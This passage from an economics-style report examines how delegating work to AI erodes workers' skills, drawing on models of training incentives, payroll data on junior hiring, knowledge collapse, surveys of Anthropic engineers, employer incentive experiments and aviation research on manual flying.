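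| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | Engagement of 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.555 | 0.645 | No engagement | 0.555 |

The least skilled workers get the most practice because they have the most to learn and earn less. The firm wants an adequate backup for when AI fails, at the lowest price, so it lets the skills of the best of the three decline. If it expects AI to fail less often in future, it lowers its skill target. The target doesn't change if AI produces better work when it functions but fails just as often.

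When workers can choose between two identical firms that pay the same wages, they prefer the job that will build more valuable skills, so a firm can use engagement to attract them. This gives it a reason to engage workers whose skill is close to AI's level. Involving them reduces output less, and they care more about gaining skill because their pay rises more steeply with each extra unit. Competition can therefore reverse the pattern in the table, giving the most practice to workers who already know the most and leaving beginners with the delegated work.

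The effect on the total amount of practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues prove that, in part of their model, competition lowers a firm's investment in skill if workers don't respond much to what a job will teach them, which is Becker's problem again. If workers respond strongly, competition can raise investment or delay it until after workers have had a chance to change firms.

One firm can also end up doing the training for both. In one example, a firm engages its workers fully, while its rival doesn't engage its own at all and later hires some of the people the first firm trained. The rival earns 7.73 per worker and the firm that trains earns 7.47. If neither firm were training, either would gain by starting, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. But in this example AI fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example is a poor guide to an office where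 AI usually works.

All these results are theoretical, and they apply only to workers who are worse than AI. In the model, workers at or above AI's level keep their skill, so it leaves out the decline among experts that worried the doctors in Ehsan and colleagues' study. The model also fixes wages by skill, although Singh and colleagues report that its main results hold in a numerical version where firms can offer bonuses.

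### When too few juniors become experts

A firm that trains too few people can try to hire experts from elsewhere, but this stops working if its rivals have also trained too few. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a Brookings commentary, describes this as a coordination failure in which an industry stops hiring juniors and some 15 years later has no seniors to recruit.

A shortage of experts would raise their pay, which would give Becker's trainees a stronger reason to pay for their own training. But they would have to predict the shortage many years ahead and find an employer willing to let them practise, even though AI was doing the same work faster.

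Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer*, a working paper revised in October 2026, models this supply of experts inside a firm. Juniors do the tasks that AI covers well, and seniors do the rest. Juniors become seniors only by practising without AI on work it doesn't cover. The rate at which they do so depends on

number of juniors × share of their work done without AI × share of tasks AI doesn't cover

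all compared with 2022. In the main simulation for 2035, the firm has 96% as many juniors as in 2022. They do 43% of their work without AI, and there is 87% as much uncovered work. Multiplying these gives 0.36, so the firm produces new seniors at about a third of the old rate. If it once had 100 seniors and replaced the five who retired each year, it would now promote fewer than two. By then it needs only 72 seniors, because AI has taken over some of their work, but it has 68.

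Nearly all of the fall comes from delegation. The rate would be 0.98 if juniors in 2035 did everything by hand, and 0.10 if a usage mandate kept everyone's AI use at 90% or more. The firm could raise the rate to 0.59 by giving juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided, but their weaker results would lower its annual output by about 4%. A manager with a short horizon would probably refuse, for the same reason the augmentation trap arises.

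In the simulation, the firm needs 15% fewer juniors by mid-2026 than in 2022, which is fairly close to the 11% fall in payroll data for young workers in exposed jobs. The simulated firm also needs at least 17% fewer seniors, but employment of experienced workers in those jobs has been flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes this mismatch to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they don't need.

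Many of the inputs are assumptions, including how skilled juniors are when they start and how skilled a senior has to be. The most questionable assumption is that only work without AI can turn a junior into a senior. A junior who works with AI and is responsible for the AI's mistakes may also learn judgement. Catrinescu acknowledges this possibility and leaves it open.

### Knowledge that nobody owns

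Some of what workers learn is useful to people they will never work with. What the analyst learned about lease accounting, for example, could help anyone in her field. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model what happens when people stop making such discoveries because AI gives them the answer to their particular problem.

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the case at hand. In the example from the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs to know how stocks differ from treasury bonds and how much risk she can tolerate. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge at once. They benefit directly from understanding their own case, but the little they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others, so they don't consider it when deciding how hard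 to work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people get the general part right 90% of the time and the specific part right 60% of the time. If they need both, they succeed 54% of the time. AI raises the specific part to 80%, so their success rate rises to 72%. But they put less effort into learning, and general knowledge slowly goes out of date. Once they get the general part right less than 67.5% of the time, they succeed less often than before they had AI, though they still save some effort.

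The decline can reinforce itself, because understanding a particular case is less useful to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. Whether it leads to collapse depends on how strongly people respond to a weaker reward for learning. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, sufficiently accurate AI eventually destroys all general knowledge. If people respond less strongly, some knowledge survives, but better AI still reduces it, and beyond a certain accuracy makes people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, can make effort less sensitive to the reward.

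Nobody has shown that effort at work is nearly that sensitive, and the paper doesn't estimate how sensitive it is. The main model also assumes that AI's advice is useless without general knowledge, and that AI produces none of that knowledge itself. In an extension where AI produces some, the stock of that knowledge no longer falls to zero.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change the conclusions about collapse. In a workplace, the older people would be seniors who explain things to juniors. They could slow the loss considerably, but only while there are enough of them. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) distinguishes the model's results from popular summaries of it and concludes that catastrophe isn't guaranteed. Kallel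 recommends better ways to pool knowledge that people have checked. In the original model, better pooling always improves welfare.

The best-known real example is Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to figures Catrinescu collected, it received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT and accelerated after its release. Many of the missing questions had probably been answered before, so the public lost little without them. Questions about new problems matter more, because a programmer who solves one privately with AI leaves no answer for the next person. The monthly counts don't separate these questions from repeats.

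### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million US workers through June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% from November 2022, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

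Employment of young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Both findings are consistent with AI replacing work that juniors used to do, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI to be the cause.

Much of the dispute is about how else exposed occupations differ from others. The table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

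| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but adjusting for them hardly changes the result. That adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss some of the effect on office work. Adjusting for remote work also makes little difference, although Lambert and Schindler found that remote work mattered much more in data from online professional profiles and job adverts.

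Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is unclear which estimate is better. If the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' education, or demand for them fell for some reason other than AI, the smaller estimate is better. But AI may be especially good at what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

A simple return to normal after the pandemic can't explain why the young workers' gap has kept widening since November 2022. Employment in exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and was falling back before ChatGPT, but by that November the gap had already returned to roughly its level in 2018 and 2019.

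The gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, it was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The interval around the survey estimate runs from a 5.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so it does not reflect the whole economy. Catrinescu notes that the OECD has judged that the role of large language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

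Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose work Brookings describes, instead compared firms, using data on 65 million workers at about 280,000 US employers. Those that adopted generative AI sharply cut junior hiring relative to those that didn't, while senior employment barely changed. This comparison comes closer to measuring AI's effect, but firms that adopt AI early may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

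Some employers plan to hire more junior workers instead. IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure its future senior staff, according to reports Catrinescu cites. A survey of US employers that spring pointed to a 5.6% rise in graduate hiring.

AI is probably part of the reason for the decline in exposed jobs, because the decline is concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks, but how much AI contributed is very uncertain. The hiring data also don't show what firms teach the people they hire. A firm could hire half as many juniors and train each one better, or keep hiring at the old rate and let them delegate everything to AI.

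The pay data provide a weak test of Becker's argument. If beginners were paying for more of their own training, their starting pay should have fallen in jobs exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and young people's starting pay, though their figures leave out bonuses. Perhaps firms don't see the extra practice as something to charge for. Or perhaps pay scales and minimum wages prevent graduates from accepting less, so firms that don't want to pay to train them hire fewer.

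## Does the loss matter if AI keeps improving?

Losing a skill does little harm if AI can reliably replace it and nobody needs it to check the AI's work. Programming hadn't reached that point by late 2026, since even at Google DeepMind people still steered or contributed to most code changes. But they may not have needed all their old skills to do so, so an employer that paid to preserve all of them might waste some money.

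### When a tool replaces a skill

People have lost skills to new tools before, without much regret. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand, and some entered instructions by flipping switches. Higher-level languages automated most of that work, so few programmers today could do it, and few employers would pay them to learn.

Preserving a skill also takes time that a worker could spend learning something else. Suppose the analyst writes reports by hand for 50 hours a year to stay in practice, and this saves her 20 hours whenever AI fails and she has to take over. The practice saves her time overall if AI fails at least three times a year. If it fails only once, she loses 30 hours, which she could have spent learning to get useful answers from a retailer's managers.

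AI is improving quickly, which strengthens this argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, already a year old, drew on tests of more than 30 systems in areas including chemistry, biology and computer security. It found that AI was matching or beating human experts in a growing number of fields. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by September 2026 it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

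### Noticing the mistake

The 50-hour calculation assumes that the analyst knows when AI has failed. Suppose the AI attributes a retailer's lower profits to weak sales, when the real cause is the change in lease accounting. The report reads well and the totals match, so she will notice the mistake only if she knows about leases. Her knowledge is therefore useful for every report she checks, as well as the few she has to write herself. She also has to explain the mistake if a client later asks about it.

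A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, either. Suppose an office uses AI to write 100 reports a month and five are wrong. If better AI cuts the error rate to 1% but the office now produces 800 reports, eight will be wrong, and somebody has to find them among the 800. Growth on that scale is possible, at least in programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

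People may also be least prepared to take over from AI where it works best. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants, and in Singh and colleagues' model, preserving a worker's skill requires giving up more when AI rarely fails.

AI's abilities are also uneven, which makes its failures harder to predict. OpenAI's system can do some research tasks that take days, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model. After an AI system does something impressive, a supervisor still can't assume it will manage a shorter task.

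Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but that people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's figure that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code.

The 88% is good evidence that Google's programmers still had work to do, but much weaker evidence that they needed to be able to write the code themselves. "Steer" could mean rewriting a faulty algorithm, which takes programming skill, or telling the AI that customers want a different button, which takes knowledge of the customers.

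Checking also seems to be taking up more of people's attention in other fields. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports that, among more than 700 software firms, AI agents increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software firms shipped. This could be because too few people were able to review the code, or because too few features were worth shipping.

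### What Anthropic's own staff reported

Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff includes both sides of the argument. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its programming agent.

| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving Claude (staff estimates) | 28% a year before | 59% |
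| Productivity gain from Claude (staff estimates) | 20% a year before | 50% |
| Longest run of actions by Claude Code without human input (average) | 9.8 in February | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 in February | 4.1 |

Staff estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. Some of that work was outside their specialism. For example, engineers who normally worked on databases and servers built user interfaces, and one said the result surprised designers. Yet more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They usually checked what Claude produced, especially when mistakes would be serious.

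Some worried about losing skills, or not gaining them. One said that with such fast output, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something." Another said that when they used to track down a difficult bug by hand, they would read a lot of documents and code that didn't help with the bug but taught them how the whole system worked. Now Claude often took them straight to the problem.

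Other engineers were losing skills and didn't mind. "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," one said, but added that the skills could come back if needed. Another thought the word "rusty" made sense only if programming would return to how it was before AI, which they didn't expect. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn.

Many people had also begun taking their questions to Claude before colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to them less often, but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. A few engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude even when they knew it could do the job, and one said that this "helps me keep myself sharp."

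Anthropic sells Claude, so the productivity estimates need particular caution. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also began by asking employees for their names, which meant they couldn't answer anonymously. Under these conditions they had little reason to invent a loss of skill, so their admissions of it are more credible than the gains they reported. But nobody tested the engineers without Claude, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost, or whether the engineer who expected the skill to come back was right. People with strong opinions about Claude may also have been more likely to respond.

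The data are more than a year old, and Claude has become much more capable since then. The engineers probably delegate more now, and some may be more or less worried than they were in 2025.

### Which skills does supervision require?

Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to program without it. If supervising Claude requires different skills, there is no paradox, and the engineers who have stopped worrying are right.

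People can clearly check some work without the skill needed to do it. An analyst can check that two totals match without being able to build the spreadsheet that produced them. Engineers at Anthropic tended to delegate this sort of task, where checking takes much less effort than doing. They kept most design decisions for themselves but were delegating more of them over time. Design and planning rose from 1% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to almost 10% by August.

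Other mistakes are visible only to someone with experience. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior might suggest. This is one anecdote, but in Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who used AI also fell furthest behind the others at finding bugs.

Experience with calculators suggests that the order of learning matters. Richard Smith and Arafat Kabir write for Work Shift that calculators generally helped pupils, but that mental arithmetic suffered among pupils who got them before learning the basics. Someone who knows roughly what 48 × 21 should be will notice if a slip on the keypad gives 10,080 instead of 1,008. They need to have understood long multiplication at some point, even if they aren't fast at it.

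Smith and Kabir doubt that AI will turn out as well as calculators did, because it affects reasoning, writing and analysis all at once and its answers look authoritative even when they are wrong. An AI system can also misinterpret a request and still produce a plausible answer, while a calculator computes exactly what the user enters.

Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to learn to write reports without AI and others to learn only by supervising AI, then giving everyone the same AI-written reports with planted mistakes. If both groups caught the same mistakes, employers could stop worrying about much of the lost practice.

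### Can people learn to supervise by supervising?

Even if supervisors need deep knowledge, they might gain it by checking AI's work. The two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who questioned the AI's code seem to have learned this way. But beginners may learn less from checking, like the junior patent lawyers in Autor and colleagues' study. Similarly, a senior engineer at Anthropic said they usually knew what Claude's answer should look like, but only because they had learned software engineering "the hard way".

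Whether the loss matters also depends on how carefully people check AI's work. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after they began working with AI agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval. The agents probably didn't cause this apparent complacency, because reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents. The developers who worked with agents kept up their own coding effort and tested slightly more than before.

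These results are reassuring about effort, but they don't show whether the developers became better or worse at spotting mistakes. Developers in the comparison group may also have used AI in ways that left no trace in their projects. If so, AI could still have made both groups less thorough.

Supervisors also need to find out when they were wrong. The analyst learns something if a client finds a mistake the day after she approves a report, but if it is found two years later, or never, she may keep approving the same mistake. More independent AI could give her even fewer chances to learn, because someone who sees only the finished report has less to question than someone who worked on it step by step. Claude Code's users at Anthropic were already sending a third fewer messages per session after six months.

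### How long will the skills be useful?

Estimates differ even within one company. Google's October report found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. He was describing AI that assists scientists, not predicting that it would soon replace them.

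Progress at Anthropic seems to have sped up. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

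In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it would still work under human supervision. Most of this evidence comes from AI research, where companies have good data and a strong incentive to automate. Automating retail accounts could take longer, particularly if clients or regulators insist that a person be responsible for them.

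The analyst can decide whether to practise without knowing exactly when reports will stop needing human checks. Suppose that, as a beginner, she gives up 3 units a year for three years to learn to write reports unaided, and the skill is then worth 3 units a year for as long as reports need those checks. She thinks they will need them for either three more years, in which case she gains nothing, or 20. With a discount rate of 0.1, she gives up about 7.8 units in today's terms, and the skill is worth about 18.2 if the longer period is right. She should therefore learn it if she puts the chance of the longer period above about 43%.

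An experienced analyst has an easier decision than a beginner. She already has the skill, so she can keep it up with a little practice and stop once she no longer needs to check AI's reports. The beginner has to complete most of her training before she finds out whether she will need it.

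## What can employers do, and what has been shown to work?

Employers can change what they reward, keep some work free of AI, or control how and when staff use it. Experiments show that rewards can change how people use AI within a single session, and studies of pilots suggest that recent practice helps maintain skills. There is very little evidence on whether such measures preserve office workers' skills, because firms that try them rarely test staff without AI.

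Most firms have done little about deskilling. In 2026 BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to pose a material threat within three to five years. Only one in ten firms had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to deal with it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

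BCG's sample was 70 executives, so one in ten is seven firms. Even if BCG had picked the executives at random, the figure of one half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The executives reported what they had noticed, and nobody tested their staff. BCG sells advice to companies, so it benefits if the problem looks common. Its examples of what firms are doing, several of which appear below, rely largely on the firms' own accounts.

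### Paying people to rely on AI less

The cheapest response is to stop rewarding AI use for its own sake, as MedTech Corp partly did when it halved its quota for AI use. Employers can go further and pay people for working things out themselves.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model why such a payment might help. A person accepts the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − λ/(γ + β)

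where λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the analyst correctly explains a fall in profits 90% of the time, and AI does so 75% of the time. If γ and β are both 10 and λ is 4, the last term is 0.2. She will accept the AI's answer as long as it is right at least 70% of the time, so she accepts it here even though her own would be better. A bonus of λ divided by her chance of being right, or about 4.4, for each correct answer she works out herself would remove this bias.

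Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to label up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept a label suggested by an image-recognition system or label the image themselves. The first group earned 6 pence per correct label. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence more if they had labelled the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence more if they had labelled the image themselves and the system was unsure.

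| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to label it themselves, then gave the AI's label | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's label directly. But many people who chose to label an image themselves then gave the AI's answer. Some of these matches were honest, since people working alone often reach the same label as the AI, but participants also described copying the AI's answer for the money.

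The differences in accuracy are tiny. They are statistically significant in the paper's weighted tests, but with 60 people in each group, a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. People in the third group also reported more mental effort than those without a bonus.

Paying the analyst extra for reports written without AI would have the same problem, because she could ask AI for the explanation, retype it and collect the bonus. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who typed out the AI's code learned no more than those who pasted it.

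### Rewarding originality

An employer can reward a quality that AI's first draft tends to lack, instead of asking how someone worked. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant, which they had to use at least once. Half could earn a bonus for originality, and the rest for technical quality, such as clear organisation.

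Among people with AI in the second trial, those offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied pitches than those offered a bonus for quality, on six of seven measures of meaning and style. They also copied less from the AI. Jo and Raghavan measured the share of three-word phrases in each pitch that came from the AI's answers, leaving out any that the person had typed first. The median share was 67% with the originality bonus and 87% with the quality bonus. The first trial's results were mostly in the same direction, but the differences in variety were not statistically significant.

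People rewarded for originality kept using AI. In the first trial they spent up to 50% more time writing prompts, though this seems to have helped them little. Jo and Raghavan think most of the extra variety came from people's own editing. The work of those rewarded for originality was still less varied than the work of people who wrote without AI. It also scored slightly lower on technical quality, as rated by a language model, than the work of people rewarded for quality.

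The trials are good evidence that people with the same tool will copy less from it if copying pays less. They don't show that originality bonuses preserve skill, because each trial lasted one session and nobody took a later test without AI. Competition may have caused part of the drop in copying, since only the highest-ranked entries earned the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

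Originality is also a poor goal for some work. The analyst's client wants the right explanation for a fall in profits, even if ten other analysts would give the same one. The analyst's employer could instead reward her for finding something important that the AI's draft missed.

### When bigger prizes help

Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper rewards for top performers, which seems to conflict with making promotion less of a race. Their argument relies on diminishing returns from routine work with AI. Suppose an analyst's first hour of this work adds 3 points to her score, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1, while an hour of her own analysis adds 1.5 points. If the prize is worth only two hours of effort, she spends both on routine work. If a bigger prize makes a third hour worthwhile, she spends it on analysis, which adds more than a third hour of routine work would.

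This stops working if the returns don't diminish, for example because an AI agent writes a third report as easily as the first. Qiu and colleagues also treat ability as fixed, so their result covers effort but not the skill people lose by delegating.

In the earlier promotion contest, delegating was worthwhile if the lost skill was worth less than (p − ½)W, where p is a lone delegator's chance of winning and W is the prize. When the manager counts reports, p is close to 1, so a bigger prize encourages delegation. But if she questions both candidates about their reports and the delegator wins only 30% of the time, the expression becomes −0.2W, and a bigger prize makes delegating even less attractive.

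Steeper rewards are therefore best suited to jobs where managers can recognise good judgement, such as senior work on unusual accounts. They are a bad idea for juniors ranked by volume. Whichever prize a firm chooses, it first has to improve what it measures. Qiu and colleagues give the example of Google, which is piloting interviews in which programmers fix broken code with an AI assistant. Interviewers judge how well candidates question and check the assistant's answers. This tests whether candidates can supervise AI, but it is a weaker test of what they could do without it.

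### Judging juniors and managers on competence

A manager could learn a good deal about the analyst by asking her to explain her report for 10 minutes without notes. If the team writes 100 reports a month, asking about every one would take almost 17 hours. Asking about a random one in five would take under three and a half hours, and the analysts would still have to be ready to explain any of their reports.

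Some employers have begun to assess this kind of competence. BCG reports that managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, judge how well employees use AI and how well they challenge its output. BCG says this has helped sustain critical thinking but gives no figures. Salesforce, a software company, found that introducing new evaluation criteria alongside new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance. It kept its usual review timetable and began rewarding people for sharing knowledge and for insights beyond their own jobs.

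Managers need a reason to spend time on such reviews. If a manager's bonus depends only on this year's output, protecting her staff's time to practice without AI costs her money. In Caosun and Aral's model, she would use less AI if she planned further ahead. A firm could encourage this by holding back part of her bonus for two or three years and tying it to how well her staff work without AI.

The firm would have to measure the change in workers' skill, because a manager who inherits an excellent team would otherwise look good while letting its skills decline. Suppose one team's average score on an unassisted test falls from 70 to 66, while another's rises from 50 to 58. The second manager has done more for her staff's skills, even though her team still scores lower. The firm should also follow the same people, including those who move to other teams, so that managers can't raise the average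 by replacing weaker staff.

No direct evidence shows that longer evaluation periods preserve skill. Managers may leave before the deferred bonus is due, or coach staff for the test. The scheme makes most sense where people stay for several years and the firm can test them on tasks close to their real work.

### Keeping some work free of AI

At Shell, early-career staff must frame a problem, test assumptions and produce a first analysis before they use AI to refine it. Shell told BCG that, in early results, staff asked better questions, gave clearer reasons for decisions and progressed faster towards independent work. The rule's contribution is hard to judge without a comparison group or test scores. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, people who used AI only at the end did well when they had 30 minutes and badly when they had 10, so a firm that copies Shell's rule may also need to loosen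 its deadlines.

Other firms set aside time for work without AI. A large Indian bank holds such a session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies, design exercises and team reviews. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day event at which teams build working prototypes without AI. The three-day event takes up a little over 1% of a working year, and the bank's sessions would take up about 5% if each lasted a whole day.

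These events are easier to organise than changes to daily work, but they may exercise the wrong skills. An analyst who discusses a case study once a month doesn't practise finding out why her totals don't match. One participant in Ehsan and colleagues' study made a radiation plan without AI every week, which is a closer substitute for practice on the job.

Small obstacles to delegation might also help. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* models people who delegate more if the AI's squared shortfall from perfect performance is smaller than their own. If an AI system has a skill of 0.8 and a worker has a skill of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, their squared shortfalls are 0.04 and 0.0625, so she delegates more and more. If a firm adds a penalty of 0.05 to each delegated task, the AI's total rises to 0.09, and she begins to delegate less. The penalty could be an extra step before she can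 hand over a task, or credit she gives up by not practising. In practice, an obstacle large enough to matter would also slow down people who were right to delegate.

A hospital could instead require trainees to complete a minimum number of cases before they get AI. This is simple to enforce, but it might harm patients. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, the share of colonoscopies in which less experienced doctors found polyps was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI. If AI caused that difference, a doctor who had to do 200 colonoscopies without it would find polyps in about 15 fewer patients. A simulator, or a supervisor who can see the AI's markings when the trainee can't, would reduce that harm.

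Law firms have a less dangerous version of the same problem. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Axios (*AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*, 2026) that junior lawyers' work has always both earned fees and trained them. If AI does that work, firms can no longer rely on clients to pay for the training. Legal Cheek (2026) describes an industry report that does not claim any firm has solved this.

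### What aviation recommends

Airlines have a much older version of this problem, because autopilots fly most of each flight but pilots must be able to take over. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the main American guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically, for entire departures and arrivals, and potentially for whole flights. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, tiredness and the crew's experience.

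The FAA also recommends regular tests of manual flying. It warns that pilots may do well on familiar exercises without having the underlying skill, so the tests should include unexpected problems. It advises against quotas, such as 10 hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The guidance isn't binding, but separate US rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, such as a take-off with a simulated engine failure.

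The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but wants them to assess carefully when pilots can practise with passengers on board. These recommendations aren't mandatory either. EASA notes that some European airlines tell pilots to use full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage them to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

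### Does manual flying preserve skill?

Practice seems to help workers keep their skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on flying a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying experience did. Pilots weren't randomly assigned to long or short routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is what we would expect if skills fade without practice.

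Pilots may not notice the decline. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but on every manoeuvre they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate. This is a good reason to test people's skills instead of asking how confident they feel.

Some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Their ability to read instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even though only two said they sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows pilots how to steer switched off. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

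Casner and colleagues also asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time without either aid. Performance on the mental tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered while automation was flying. The sample is small, but the finding is discouraging for office workers, whose skills are mostly mental.

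*Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, reports more mixed results. It compares 24 pilots, of whom eight were flying regularly, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Those away longest gathered and combined information slightly less often. But time away didn't fully explain who had lost skill or knowledge, and groups of eight are too small to show much about how often pilots need to practise.

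None of these studies tests the FAA's guidance, which would require comparing pilots at airlines that adopted it with similar pilots elsewhere. Many airlines don't seem to follow it closely. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers) in which respondents said many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying on passenger flights.

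Some pilots also avoided practising because airlines record flight data, and a less precise approach might get them flagged. An office could easily discourage practice in the same way. If the analyst's manager tells her to write one report a month by hand but still compares her monthly total with her colleague's, she has good reason to skip it. The manager needs to exclude that report from the count or assign her fewer reports overall.

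### Paying for learning time and staging access

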